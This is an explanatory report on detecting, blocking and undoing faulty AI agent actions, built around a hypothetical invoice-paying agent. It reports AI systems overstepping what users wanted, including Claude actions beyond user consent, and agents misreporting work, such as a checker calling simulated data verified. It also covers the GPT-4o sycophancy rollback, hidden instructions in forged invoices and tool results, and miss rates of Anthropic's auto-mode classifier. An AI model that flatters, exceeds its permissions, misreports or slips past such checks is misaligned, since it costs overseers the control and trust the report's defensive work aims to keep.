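An invoice agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the old version pays every invoice marked "ready", while the new version uses "ready" for invoices that match an order but still await approval. If the company restores the old version without changing those marks, the agent will pay every invoice that was awaiting approval.

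Knight got no warning from the staged installation, presumably because there were no orders for the new programme until 1 August. A staged release can reveal a version's faults only once that version receives real work.

Knight did have other signals. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the router.

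The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. If the invoice agent malfunctions, the company should likewise suspend the agent's permission to pay before working out which version is safe to restore, since paying most invoices an hour late does little harm.

### Staged release and automatic triggers

In a staged release, a new version receives a small share of the work first and more as results come in. An automatic trigger withdraws it if a quality measure falls below a set limit. AWS recommends starting with 5–10% of the work and being able to restore the earlier version within five minutes. The benefit depends mostly on how quickly the company learns of errors, such as incorrect invoices.

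Suppose the current version gets 2% of invoices wrong and a faulty new one gets 6% wrong. A checker labels each invoice "right" or "wrong", and a sequential test updates a score, starting from zero, after every label. A wrong invoice changes the score by $\ln(0.06/0.02) \approx 1.099$ and a right one changes it by $\ln(0.94/0.98) \approx -0.0417$. If the score reaches $\ln(0.90/0.01) \approx 4.50$, the trigger withdraws the new version. If it falls to $\ln(0.10/0.99) \approx -2.29$, the new version passes.

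These limits give about a 1% chance of withdrawing a version that is as good as the old one, and a 10% chance of passing one with 6% errors. Dividing the average final score by the average change per invoice gives the approximate number of labels needed for the faulty version:

$$n \approx \frac{0.90 \times 4.50 - 0.10 \times 2.29}{0.06 \times 1.099 - 0.94 \times 0.0417} \approx 143$$

The test needs about 140 labelled invoices on average, about nine of them wrong. If labels arrive immediately, it needs the same number whether the new version handles 5% of the work or all of it, but it takes about nine minutes at full volume and nearly three hours at 5%.

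If each label arrives four hours late, the new version keeps processing invoices while the company waits. At full volume, it handles another 4,000 and gets 240 wrong, compared with 12 wrong out of another 200 at 5% of that volume.

| Share of work given to the new version | Wrong invoices if labels arrive immediately | Additional wrong invoices if labels arrive four hours late | Total with late labels |
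|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 9 | about 240 | about 249 |
| 5% | about 9 | about 12 | about 21 |

The old version would also have made some of these mistakes. At a 2% error rate, it would have got 80 of the 4,000 invoices wrong.

It is unrealistic to expect people to label every invoice immediately at full volume. A clerk who takes one minute per invoice can label 60 an hour and needs almost two and a half hours to label 143. By then, a fully released version has handled about 2,400 invoices and got about 143 wrong. A version released to 5% of invoices handles only 50 an hour, so the same clerk can keep up, and only about nine invoices are wrong by the time 143 are labelled. A staged release therefore helps even if the clerk's speed is the only source of delay.

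The company must also keep the share at 5% until the test reaches a result. According to paddo, the hosting company Vercel raises the share from 5% to 10%, 25% and then 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. On that schedule, if labels arrive four hours late, only about 100 invoices would have labels by the end of the first stage, so the faulty version would often move to 10% before the test had enough evidence. If the company learns of errors only from suppliers' complaints three weeks later, a six-hour stage provides no useful evidence.

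Small stages can also easily miss rare faults. If one invoice in 10,000 has a forged account number, a five-day shadow trial on every invoice would almost certainly include a forgery, but a five-day stage covering 5% of invoices has a 78% chance of including none.

The test is also tuned to detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%. If the rate rises to only 4% (200 more wrong invoices a day at full volume), the test will pass the version about half the time. Lower limits would catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms.

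False alarms also add up if the company keeps the test running after the release. A version that is still at 2% passes after about 120 invoices on average, so restarting the test after each pass means about 85 tests a day. With a 1% chance of a false alarm in each, the company should expect nearly one unnecessary withdrawal a day. A permanent monitor therefore needs a higher limit for withdrawal than a one-time release test, which makes it slower to react.

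The payments company Stripe made 5,978 releases of its payment software in a year and automatically reversed 1,100 of them, according to paddo, who points out that Stripe didn't say how many of the reversals were false alarms. The figures show that frequent automatic rollback is practical for ordinary software, but not how many faults it stopped.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trigger works only if it measures the right things, as OpenAI found when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The model's mistakes there were bad answers rather than actions in a company's systems, so the case shows how a company notices and reverses a faulty version, but not how to repair what an agent has done.

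The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to several training changes made together, one of which rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes the combination weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

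OpenAI's automatic tests before release generally looked good, as did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. OpenAI released the model because the trial users liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The trial should have detected the fault but probably counted it in the update's favour, because it measured user approval and users tend to approve of agreeable answers. OpenAI had already trained the model partly on the same signal. An automatic trigger based on thumbs-up ratings would probably not have withdrawn the update, however slowly OpenAI had released it. Supplier complaints would be a similarly poor measure for the invoice agent, because suppliers would have little reason to complain about a version that pays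 every invoice without question.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the problem was clear. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

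The whole episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that the product had 500 million weekly users. A company with one invoice agent could switch versions much faster, but if its rollback also took 24 hours, an agent with a 6% error rate would get another 600 invoices wrong unless someone suspended it first. A quick prompt change is also riskier for an agent that makes payments, because it creates a new version that hasn't gone through the release checks.

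OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the user trial looks good. The model it restored is no longer available in ChatGPT, and eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) gives its retirement date as 13 February 2026.

Anthropic had a similar problem with an actual agent, its coding tool Claude Code. According to paddo, an analysis Anthropic published in April 2026 traced weeks of quality complaints to three changes, including an instruction to be less wordy that made the code worse. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. Anthropic said it would introduce changes of this kind more gradually and observe them for longer.

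### How often companies withdraw agents

Withdrawals seem to be common, although the main figures come from a vendor. Sinch, which sells messaging and voice infrastructure to businesses, commissioned a survey of 2,527 directors and executives responsible for AI in customer communications. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), an independent panel recruited them from organisations with at least 1,000 employees across ten countries.

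Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports that 74% of organisations that had put a customer-facing agent into service had shut one down or rolled one back because of what it calls a governance failure. The most common reason was exposure of personal or other confidential data (31%). About a fifth named false statements or risk to the brand, and about a sixth named an inability to trace what the agent had done. The survey asked whether an organisation had ever withdrawn an agent, so one brief withdrawal counts the same as ten long ones. It also combined shutdowns with rollbacks, so it doesn't show how many firms had an earlier version to return to.

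Organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature reported more withdrawals, at 81%. Sinch attributes this to these firms seeing failures that others miss. This is plausible because, as Sinch's *The rollback rate is the wrong metric* points out, standard monitoring shows whether a system is running, not whether its answers are right. An agent can tell a customer about a refund policy that no longer exists while every technical indicator looks normal. The answers also depend on who responds. In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 77% of technical leaders reported withdrawals, against 69% of business leaders, which may be because business leaders don't hear about every withdrawal.

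Mature firms may also just have more agents. Sinch's *Investing in trust isn’t enough* (2026) describes how growing programmes add agents and channels, each of which needs more controls. If each agent independently had a 30% chance of being withdrawn at some point, 76% of firms with four agents and 83% of firms with five would have withdrawn at least one. One extra agent per firm would therefore produce a gap as large as the survey's, even if mature firms were no better at detecting failures.

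The causation could also run the other way, since having to withdraw an agent gives a firm good reason to strengthen its guardrails. The survey recorded past withdrawals and current maturity at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

Sinch interprets low withdrawal rates in conflicting ways. It treats them as a likely sign of poor monitoring, but its brochure on Europe, the Middle East and Africa, *The AI Production Paradox*, credits privacy discipline for that region's lower rate of withdrawals caused by data leaks. Either interpretation could be correct, but without an independent count of failures, the survey results don't support one over the other. Sinch's *74% of enterprises have rolled back live AI customer communications agents* (2026) uses the same results to argue that businesses need better communications infrastructure, which Sinch sells.

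Greg Carlucci, a Gartner analyst, told the trade publication CX Dive that he saw the high rate as almost positive, since some problems appear only once customers use an agent. That is reasonable for an awkward answer that the company quickly corrects, but less reassuring for exposed data, which led nearly a third of firms to withdraw an agent. Withdrawing the agent can't make that data confidential again.

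Withdrawing an agent also leaves its work for someone else. In Sinch's survey, 35% of respondents named a surge in work for human support staff as the main consequence of an agent's failure. If the invoice agent's first version fails, the company has no earlier version to restore, so clerks have to process the invoices by hand. If each invoice takes five minutes, matching the agent's 1,000 invoices an hour would require about 83 clerks. With fewer clerks, the company would have to let invoices wait and decide which suppliers to pay first.

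## How are an agent's actions checked before they take effect?

The forged €18,000 invoice from the earlier example could also include a notice that the supplier has changed banks. The agent might then write the new account number into the supplier record and order the payment. An action check runs before a call takes effect, so it could stop either the record change or the payment.

### Format checks

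A format check compares a call with the tool's definition. It rejects a payment order that has no amount or uses a currency the bank doesn't accept. European account numbers include two check digits, so the check can also catch most mistyped ones. The forger's account number is genuine, so both calls pass the check.

Invented values also pass if the definition requires only text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Some agents had given a tool a placeholder, such as the file path "path_to_local_copy", and the tool reported success. A stricter definition, such as a supplier field that accepts only numbers in the database, prevents an agent from inventing a supplier, though the agent can still pick the wrong one.

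### Permission rules

A permission rule specifies which tools an agent may call and with which values. A rule that a payment's account number must match the supplier record would have stopped the original €18,000 payment, but it doesn't stop this one because the agent changed the record before paying. The agent is allowed to make each call, but making them in this order causes the harm.

A rule can take the order of actions into account, for example by holding every payment to an account number that changed in the last ten days. This would stop the forger, but someone has to think of the rule beforehand, and the system has to record when each number changed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that applied such rules to existing logs of agents' work. The rules caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, because the logs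 lacked approvals and timestamps.

The company will probably have to write such rules itself. Shah and Kathrotia also cite an audit of three frameworks for building agents, which found that all three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked by default the values an agent passed to those tools.

No wording in an invoice can change the result of a fixed rule. Fixed rules are also fast. Shah and Kathrotia's prototype took a median of 22 microseconds to check and log an action.

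### Spending and volume limits

Suppose the agent normally pays out €2 million an hour. The company caps single payments at €20,000 and the hourly total at €3 million. The €18,000 payment is within both limits.

Limits work better against errors that repeat. A faulty version that paid every invoice twice would spend €4 million an hour and reach the cap after 45 minutes, by which time it would have paid €1.5 million in duplicates. A cap of €500,000 for every ten minutes allows the same hourly total but would stop that version after seven and a half minutes and €250,000 in duplicates. The shorter period would cause more false alarms, since several large invoices sometimes arrive together.

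A lower cap for accounts the company has never paid before would catch the forger's payment. The cap has to apply to the total sent to each account, or the forger could get €18,000 through as four payments of €4,500.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, also called Cordon, that limits how many files an agent's command can delete. For example, a permission rule would let an agent run a cleanup command inside a folder it is allowed to change, even if the command deleted too many files. Cordon runs the command on a copy of the folder first. If the command deletes more files than the limit allows, Cordon discards the deletions before they reach the real folder.

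### Dry runs

A dry run carries out an action on a copy of the system and lists what would change. In Cordon, the agent can see and keep working with its own file changes, but the real files don't change until the whole task passes its checks.

A dry run exposes effects that the tool call itself doesn't show. In one of Chen and colleagues' test cases, an agent runs a helper command. The command has a routine name, but it adds data to a file that controls remote access to the computer, and the dry run shows this change.

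For the forged invoice, a dry run would list a new account number in the supplier record, a closed invoice and €18,000 leaving the bank account. The list would be the same if an honest supplier had changed banks. The dry run can't show who owns the new account, because a copy of the company's systems doesn't contain that information.

A dry run's result can also go out of date. If a clerk pays the same invoice by hand after the dry run, the agent's order becomes a duplicate, so the company should repeat the relevant checks just before releasing the payment. A dry run also needs a copy of the system to test on. Files are easy to copy, but there may be no copy of an accounting service that another company runs. Cordon either blocks tools whose effects it can't contain or records that they acted outside its control.

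### Holding actions in a queue

Cordon doesn't send emails, payments and other outgoing actions immediately. It holds them in a queue until it has checked the task as a whole. Chen and colleagues state the condition for releasing a task $T$ as

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

The task must satisfy the constraints $C_t$ that apply at that moment: what the user wants, what the agent may do and what company policy allows. Its external effects $E$ must still be in the queue, and the system must still be able to restore any data the task has overwritten ($W$) or deleted ($D$).

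To judge validity, Cordon records where each value came from. For the forged invoice, it would trace the new account number from the PDF to the supplier record and then to the payment order. Under one of its rules, untrusted content can't justify a sensitive change without further validation. A company that classified bank details as sensitive could use this rule to hold both the new account number and the payment, even though each call passes the permission rules on its own.

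Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Checks modelled on existing defences, such as output filters and rules for individual tools, stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers designed the tasks around the kind of risk Cordon addresses and built simplified versions of the competing defences themselves. The result supports checking a task as a whole, but it gives little indication of how many harmful actions Cordon would miss in a company.

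Even a simple one-hour delay before payments go out is useful. If the agent orders a payment to a forger at 10:05 and a clerk notices at 10:30, the clerk can cancel it. About 1,000 payments would be waiting at any time, and suppliers with 30-day terms would hardly notice the delay. But an agent that needs the bank's confirmation number to finish a ledger entry must leave the entry open and return to it later. And if nobody notices the wrong payment within the hour, it still goes out at 11:05.

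### A second model as judge

Some questions don't fit a fixed rule, such as whether a notice about new bank details looks genuine. A second language model can read the notice and judge it, but this costs more than a fixed rule, and the answer may vary. The notice may also contain instructions aimed at the second model. Shah and Kathrotia describe a compromise in which the model only extracts facts and a fixed rule makes the decision. In this case, the model would report that the PDF announces a change of bank, and the rule would send every such invoice to a clerk.

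Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a wrong decision, and it withholds the tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. But this also prevents the classifier from checking whether the agent looked up a value or made it up. For the invoice agent, such a classifier would receive the new account number and the payment order, but not the forged PDF that the number came from.

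The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and blocks when in doubt. In a sample of 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's employees, it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage reasons about the actions the first has blocked, which reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%. However, adding the second stage also let more of the dangerous actions through. In a test of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, the first stage alone missed 1.8%, and the two stages together missed 5.7%.

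The full classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A manager who tells the invoice agent to pay this week's invoices hasn't agreed to new bank details either.

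If the same rates applied to 10,000 payments a day, a clerk would review about 40 false alarms a day, compared with 850 from the first stage alone. If the company received one forged invoice a day, it would still pay one about every six days. Payments differ from coding commands, so the real rates might be much better or worse.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 97% of permission requests are approved. It also describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request for a clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked all but six of the commands that testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands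 instead of 937.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than an accountant responsible for a company's money. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. The experiment is good evidence that auto mode works better than people who approve actions out of habit, but it didn't compare auto mode with careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

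An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, also tested auto mode for Anthropic using attacks with hidden instructions, and none of the 720 attacks succeeded. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so this test can't show much benefit from the classifier.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The invoice agent could use a similar rule, since an agent that keeps proposing forbidden payments has probably misunderstood something.

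### Letting reversibility decide

Auto mode treats actions differently depending on how easily someone can reverse them. Reading a file needs no check. Editing a file inside the project doesn't need one either, because developers can review the edit and restore the old text. Commands and most other actions go to the classifier.

The invoice agent could follow a similar scheme. Purchase order lookups run immediately, as do ledger entries that a clerk can correct. A payment to an account the company has paid before waits in the queue for an hour. A payment to a new account goes to a person, who phones the supplier. If 40 suppliers change accounts each day and each call takes ten minutes, the calls add up to just under seven hours of work a day, compared with 167 hours for reviewing every payment.

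Changes to a supplier's bank details need the same checks as the payment that will use them. A simple scheme would let the agent change the account number without a check because the old one is easy to restore, but that is true only until the next payment.

*POLAR*, a system by Kang, Cho and colleagues, bases its reversibility score on relations between the available tools. A person first records these, for instance that one tool exactly reverses another or partly makes up for it. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches these relations for a sequence of steps $\pi$ that would undo it, and also consults the current state of the data. Each step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1, and the weakest step determines the result:

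$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

A step that exactly reverses the action scores $w$, the person's confidence in the recorded relation. A step that reverses it only under some condition scores $w$ when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A step that compensates for the action but leaves some loss scores $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the rating given to that loss. For example, if a company is 95% confident that a supplier will refund a mistaken payment and rates the loss at 0.10, the score is $0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$. This is above POLAR's threshold of 0.80, so the payment goes ahead. If the company rates the loss at 0.20, the score drops to 0.76 and POLAR blocks the payment. Actions that permanently use something up or have an effect outside the system score 0.

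POLAR therefore blocks all payments, including legitimate ones, if the company records them as external effects, and allows all of them, including the forger's, if it records them as refundable. To block only the forger's payment, POLAR would need the recorded relations to include a condition such as whether the company has paid the account before.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six fairly small models. They ran each of the 18 combinations of model and company 150 times with POLAR and 150 times without. POLAR raised the average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, in eight of the 18. On the airline tasks, scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 for four of the six models but fell by 0.07 and 0.12 for the two strongest. On the retail tasks, scores for the same two fell by 0.24 and 0.21.

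Of the 1,745 actions that POLAR blocked, 52% had no recorded way to be undone and 48% had an external effect. In retail, the most frequently blocked actions were returns and exchanges, which customers often legitimately want.

The airline gains don't show that POLAR's search for ways to undo a change is useful. When the researchers restricted POLAR to exact inverses, which none of the airline tools had, it refused almost every change and still gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version in that experiment. This may be because a weak agent makes so many bad changes that refusing nearly all of them helps. Kang and colleagues also caution that the task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

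POLAR can also ask the user to confirm an action instead of blocking it, which seems a better fit for returns and payments. The researchers withheld the results for this option because their records were inconsistent, so its benefit is unknown.

### Well-formed, permitted and reversible

A format check, a permission rule and a reversibility score answer separate questions, and passing one implies nothing about the others.

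| Proposed action | Well-formed? | Permitted? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an invoice with the date "soon" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read the payroll | Yes | No | Nothing to undo |
| Pay €18,000 to the forger | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Extend the wrong supplier's payment terms | Yes | Yes | Yes, until someone relies on them |

The last action passes all three tests but is still a mistake. Catching it requires information about which supplier the manager meant.

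### When the checker shares the agent's mistake

A second check adds little if it relies on the same faulty information as the agent. Suppose the agent gets 100 payments wrong and a checker misses 10% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the agent's errors, ten wrong payments get through. But if half of the errors come from a faulty record that the checker also uses, it misses all 50 of those and five of the rest, so 55 get through.

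A checker can miss a mistake when it relies on records that the agent has changed. For example, if an agent copies the account number from a forged invoice into the supplier record, a checker that compares the payment with that record will find that the numbers match. A better model doesn't necessarily catch the mistake. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a weaker and a stronger model both accepted a result in a database recovery task, although the evidence for its content came from the database that the agent had repaired.

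Using the same model to act and to check is less of a problem if the checker looks at something new. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can concentrate on one claim and look up evidence that the first attempt never used. But the checker won't find a mistake in a claim it doesn't examine.

An agent's check of its own work is more reliable when it reports an error than when it reports none. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line. Their checks were right about 93% of the time when they reported an error, but only about 52% of the time when they reported none. This supports holding a payment when the invoice agent objects to it, but not releasing one just because the agent approves.

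In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the log contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the places as verified. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the mistake in 74% of all the runs. A language model made these assessments, and nobody reran the tasks with such a judge, so the estimate is a reason to have a judge check this evidence but doesn't measure how many failures that would prevent.

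A useful payment checker would compare the payment order with evidence the agent didn't use. This might be last month's bank statement, which shows the supplier's old account number, or a copy of the supplier record that the agent can't change. If a clerk reviews the payment, the clerk should phone the supplier on a number the company had on file before the invoice arrived, because the number on a forged invoice probably belongs to the forger.

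## How are an agent's completed actions undone?

If a faulty action gets past every check, the company can deal with its effects by restoring a snapshot, running the inverse of each action, starting with the most recent, or taking compensating actions. All of these need preparation, such as copying data beforehand and logging changes as the agent makes them.

### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of a system's data at one moment. To restore it, the company stops the agent, picks the last snapshot from before the mistake and overwrites the current data with it. This works even if nobody knows exactly what the agent did, but it also discards everyone else's work since the snapshot. A company that restores a midnight snapshot at noon loses twelve hours of legitimate changes.

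Frequent snapshots reduce this loss. *AgentRewind* records the agent's working folder after every model call and every tool call. To go back, it compares the current folder with the saved one, deletes files that the saved one lacks and restores the rest from the saved copy. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that saving the agent's own state each time adds overhead that grows with the amount of text the agent is working with.

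Restoring an earlier state can itself be a mistake. *Checkpoints and Rollback*, Nous Research's documentation for the Hermes agent, describes two precautions. The user can preview the differences before restoring anything, and Hermes saves the current state first so that the user can reverse the restore.

### Replaying inverse actions in reverse order

An inverse action writes back the value that a change replaced, so the system has to log each old value before the agent overwrites it. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's payment terms from 30 days to 45, and later from 45 to 60. The log contains the old values 30 and 45. The undo has to start with the newest entry, writing 45 and then 30. Starting with the oldest would leave the terms at 45 days instead of the original 30.

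When one change depends on another, the dependent change has to be undone first. If an agent registered a supplier and then entered an invoice for it, the rollback has to remove the invoice before the supplier.

Undoing an agent's changes from a log leaves other records alone, but the log must be complete. If the agent runs a script that changes 400 records, a log of its tool calls may contain only one entry and none of the old values.

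### Compensating actions and sagas

As mentioned earlier, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, paired each step of a long process with a compensating action. In such a saga, other work can run between the steps, so a long process doesn't delay shorter ones. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that has run. If the first $k$ steps succeed and the next one fails, the system runs

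$$T_1,\, T_2,\, \dots,\, T_k,\, C_k,\, \dots,\, C_2,\, C_1$$

where $C_i$ is the compensating action for step $T_i$.

Suppose the invoice agent enters an invoice in the ledger, closes the purchase order and then tells the bank to pay. If the bank rejects the payment, the system reopens the purchase order and enters a credit for the same amount. The payment goes last so that a failure in the ledger or the purchase order never leaves the company asking a supplier for a refund.

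Other people can see and use the result of each step before the sequence finishes. If somebody runs the monthly cost report after the ledger entry and before the credit, the report includes an invoice that the company never paid, and the later credit doesn't correct the report. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that compensation may not reverse every external consequence.

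In an ordinary program, a developer writes the compensating actions in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it's less clear who should write them. According to *POLAR*, the SagaLLM system generates them with a language model when it plans the workflow, and runs them in reverse order after a failure. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a looser approach, in which the agent is prompted to recover and the model infers what to undo from its context and the tool descriptions. The model also has to find the right inputs, such as the payment number that a refund request needs. Undoing an action this way can therefore go wrong in the same ways as the original action.

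The *Five-Plane* architecture requires the designer to attach a compensating action to each action with side effects, and to label actions as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable. Non-compensable actions need explicit authorisation. Ding and colleagues add that each outside effect should be linked to the records that justified it. If a company discovers that an invoice was forged, it can follow the links to every payment the invoice caused.

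Ding and colleagues found no work in their survey that measured an agent's ability to reverse its tools' effects after its authority had lapsed. This gap matters in practice because suspending a faulty agent's permissions is usually the right first response. The company should give the rollback process its own credentials so that the suspension doesn't block it.

### Four hundred supplier records

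Suppose suppliers have signed new contracts and an agent has to update their payment terms. It misreads the contract file and, at 10:00, changes 400 records from 30 days to 60. By noon, staff have phoned 30 of these suppliers and corrected their records to 45 days. Then somebody decides to undo the agent's work.

If the company restores a snapshot from 9:55, all 400 records return to 30 days. This erases the 30 corrections, and staff may not notice because 30 days looks plausible. The restore also removes any supplier registered after 9:55.

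A selective undo compares three values for each record $i$: the value $b_i$ before the agent's change, the value $a_i$ that the agent wrote, and the current value $x_i$.

$$\text{undo}(i) = \begin{cases} \text{write back } b_i & \text{if } x_i = a_i \\ \text{refer to a person} & \text{if } x_i \neq a_i \end{cases}$$

| Payment terms | 370 records nobody corrected | 30 corrected records |
|---|---|---|
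| Before the agent's change | 30 days | 30 days |
| After the agent's change | 60 days | 60 days |
| At noon | 60 days | 45 days |
| After a snapshot restore | 30 days | 30 days (corrections lost) |
| After a selective undo | 30 days | 45 days (referred to a person) |

If a clerk needs five minutes per record, the 30 referred cases take two and a half hours. Checking all 400 by hand would take more than 33 hours.

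A person needs to review the 30 records because a changed value isn't always a correction. A clerk who didn't know about the mistake might have given a supplier ten more days on top of the agent's 60. Restoring the original 30 days would then remove the clerk's extension, while leaving 70 would keep the agent's error.

The rule can also revert a correct value. If a clerk checked a record, found that 60 days was right for that supplier and left it alone, the undo changes it back to 30. Somebody may have scheduled a payment using the wrong terms, and restoring the record doesn't reschedule the payment. The system has to compare and write back in one indivisible step. Otherwise, a clerk could save a correction between the two, and the undo would overwrite it.

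If the log lacks the old values, the company can restore the snapshot to a separate copy of the database and read them there. The company still needs to know which 400 records the agent changed and what the agent wrote to them.

Coding agents face the same problem when a user edits files alongside them. Nous Research says Hermes preserves the user's edits during a restore. IBM says rollback in its coding agent Bob captures only changes made during Bob's tasks, and lists manual edits outside those tasks as a limitation.

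### How STRATUS decides what to undo

In the supplier example, a person decided that something had gone wrong. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) automates this decision for a group of agents that repair failures in cloud services. A repair can make a service worse, for instance by stopping one that was only slow, so STRATUS measures the state of the service before and after each attempt and undoes the attempt if the service has got worse.

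The severity of a state $s$ is

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of alerts, $|V|$ the number of violated service commitments and $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. With all weights set to 1, eight alerts, three violations and one unhealthy machine give a severity of 12.

One agent detects failures and another diagnoses them, and neither can change anything. A third agent makes repairs as follows:

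1. It records the current state, $s_{\text{pre}}$.
2. It runs up to 20 commands, which lead to a new state, $s_{\text{post}}$.
3. It keeps the result ("commits") if the system hasn't crashed and $\mu(s_{\text{post}}) \le \mu(s_{\text{pre}})$. Otherwise it aborts, and a fourth agent restores $s_{\text{pre}}$.

Because the check comes at the end, a repair may temporarily make things worse. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS commits the changes. In another, installing a bad program version raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS aborts the repair and returns severity to 15.

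STRATUS undoes completed actions by applying inverse actions. Before each change, it records the state of the affected component and puts the record on top of a stack. To undo, it takes records off the top, so it reverses the newest change first. This is fairly easy in Kubernetes, the software that manages the services in these tests, because an operator declares what state a component should have and Kubernetes works towards it. The undo agent can therefore declare the old state again. It follows the stack without using a language model to decide what to reverse.

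STRATUS rejects commands that it can't undo, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. A company could similarly let its invoice agent mark a supplier as inactive but not delete the record.

The limit of 20 commands comes from an experiment that allowed agents between 3 and 30 steps in total. With GPT-4o, STRATUS's success rate rose from 0% at three steps to about 54% at ten, and none of the agents improved much beyond 15 steps. The limit is therefore based on how many steps the agents needed, not on how much damage 20 commands can do. If the invoice agent makes two changes per invoice, 20 commands would cover ten invoices.

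### The proof and its benchmark results

Chen and colleagues prove by induction that severity between transactions never exceeds its starting value $b$. The claim holds at the start, when severity is exactly $b$. Suppose it holds for the current state. If an agent only reads, the state doesn't change. If a transaction commits, the rule ensures that severity is no higher than before. If a transaction aborts, the undo restores the earlier state, whose severity was at most $b$. The claim therefore holds for the next state, and so for all later ones.

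The proof applies only to what the other agents see between transactions. Customers also use the service during a transaction, and in the bad program version example they experience a severity of 30 until the undo finishes. The 20-command limit restricts how many changes the agent can make before the check, but it doesn't limit severity in the meantime.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures and compared it with the reference agent for each.

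| Model | STRATUS on AIOpsLab (13 problems) | Reference agent on AIOpsLab | STRATUS on ITBench (18 problems) | Reference agent on ITBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 46.2% | 50.0% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 7.7% | 19.4% | not reported |
| Llama 3.3 | 23.1% | 15.4% | 28.0% | 5.7% |

The samples are small, and 69.2% means nine of 13 problems. Changing only GPT-4o's randomness setting moved STRATUS's success rate on AIOpsLab between 33% and 69%. STRATUS was also slower and more expensive than the reference agent, averaging 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem with GPT-4o on AIOpsLab, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21.

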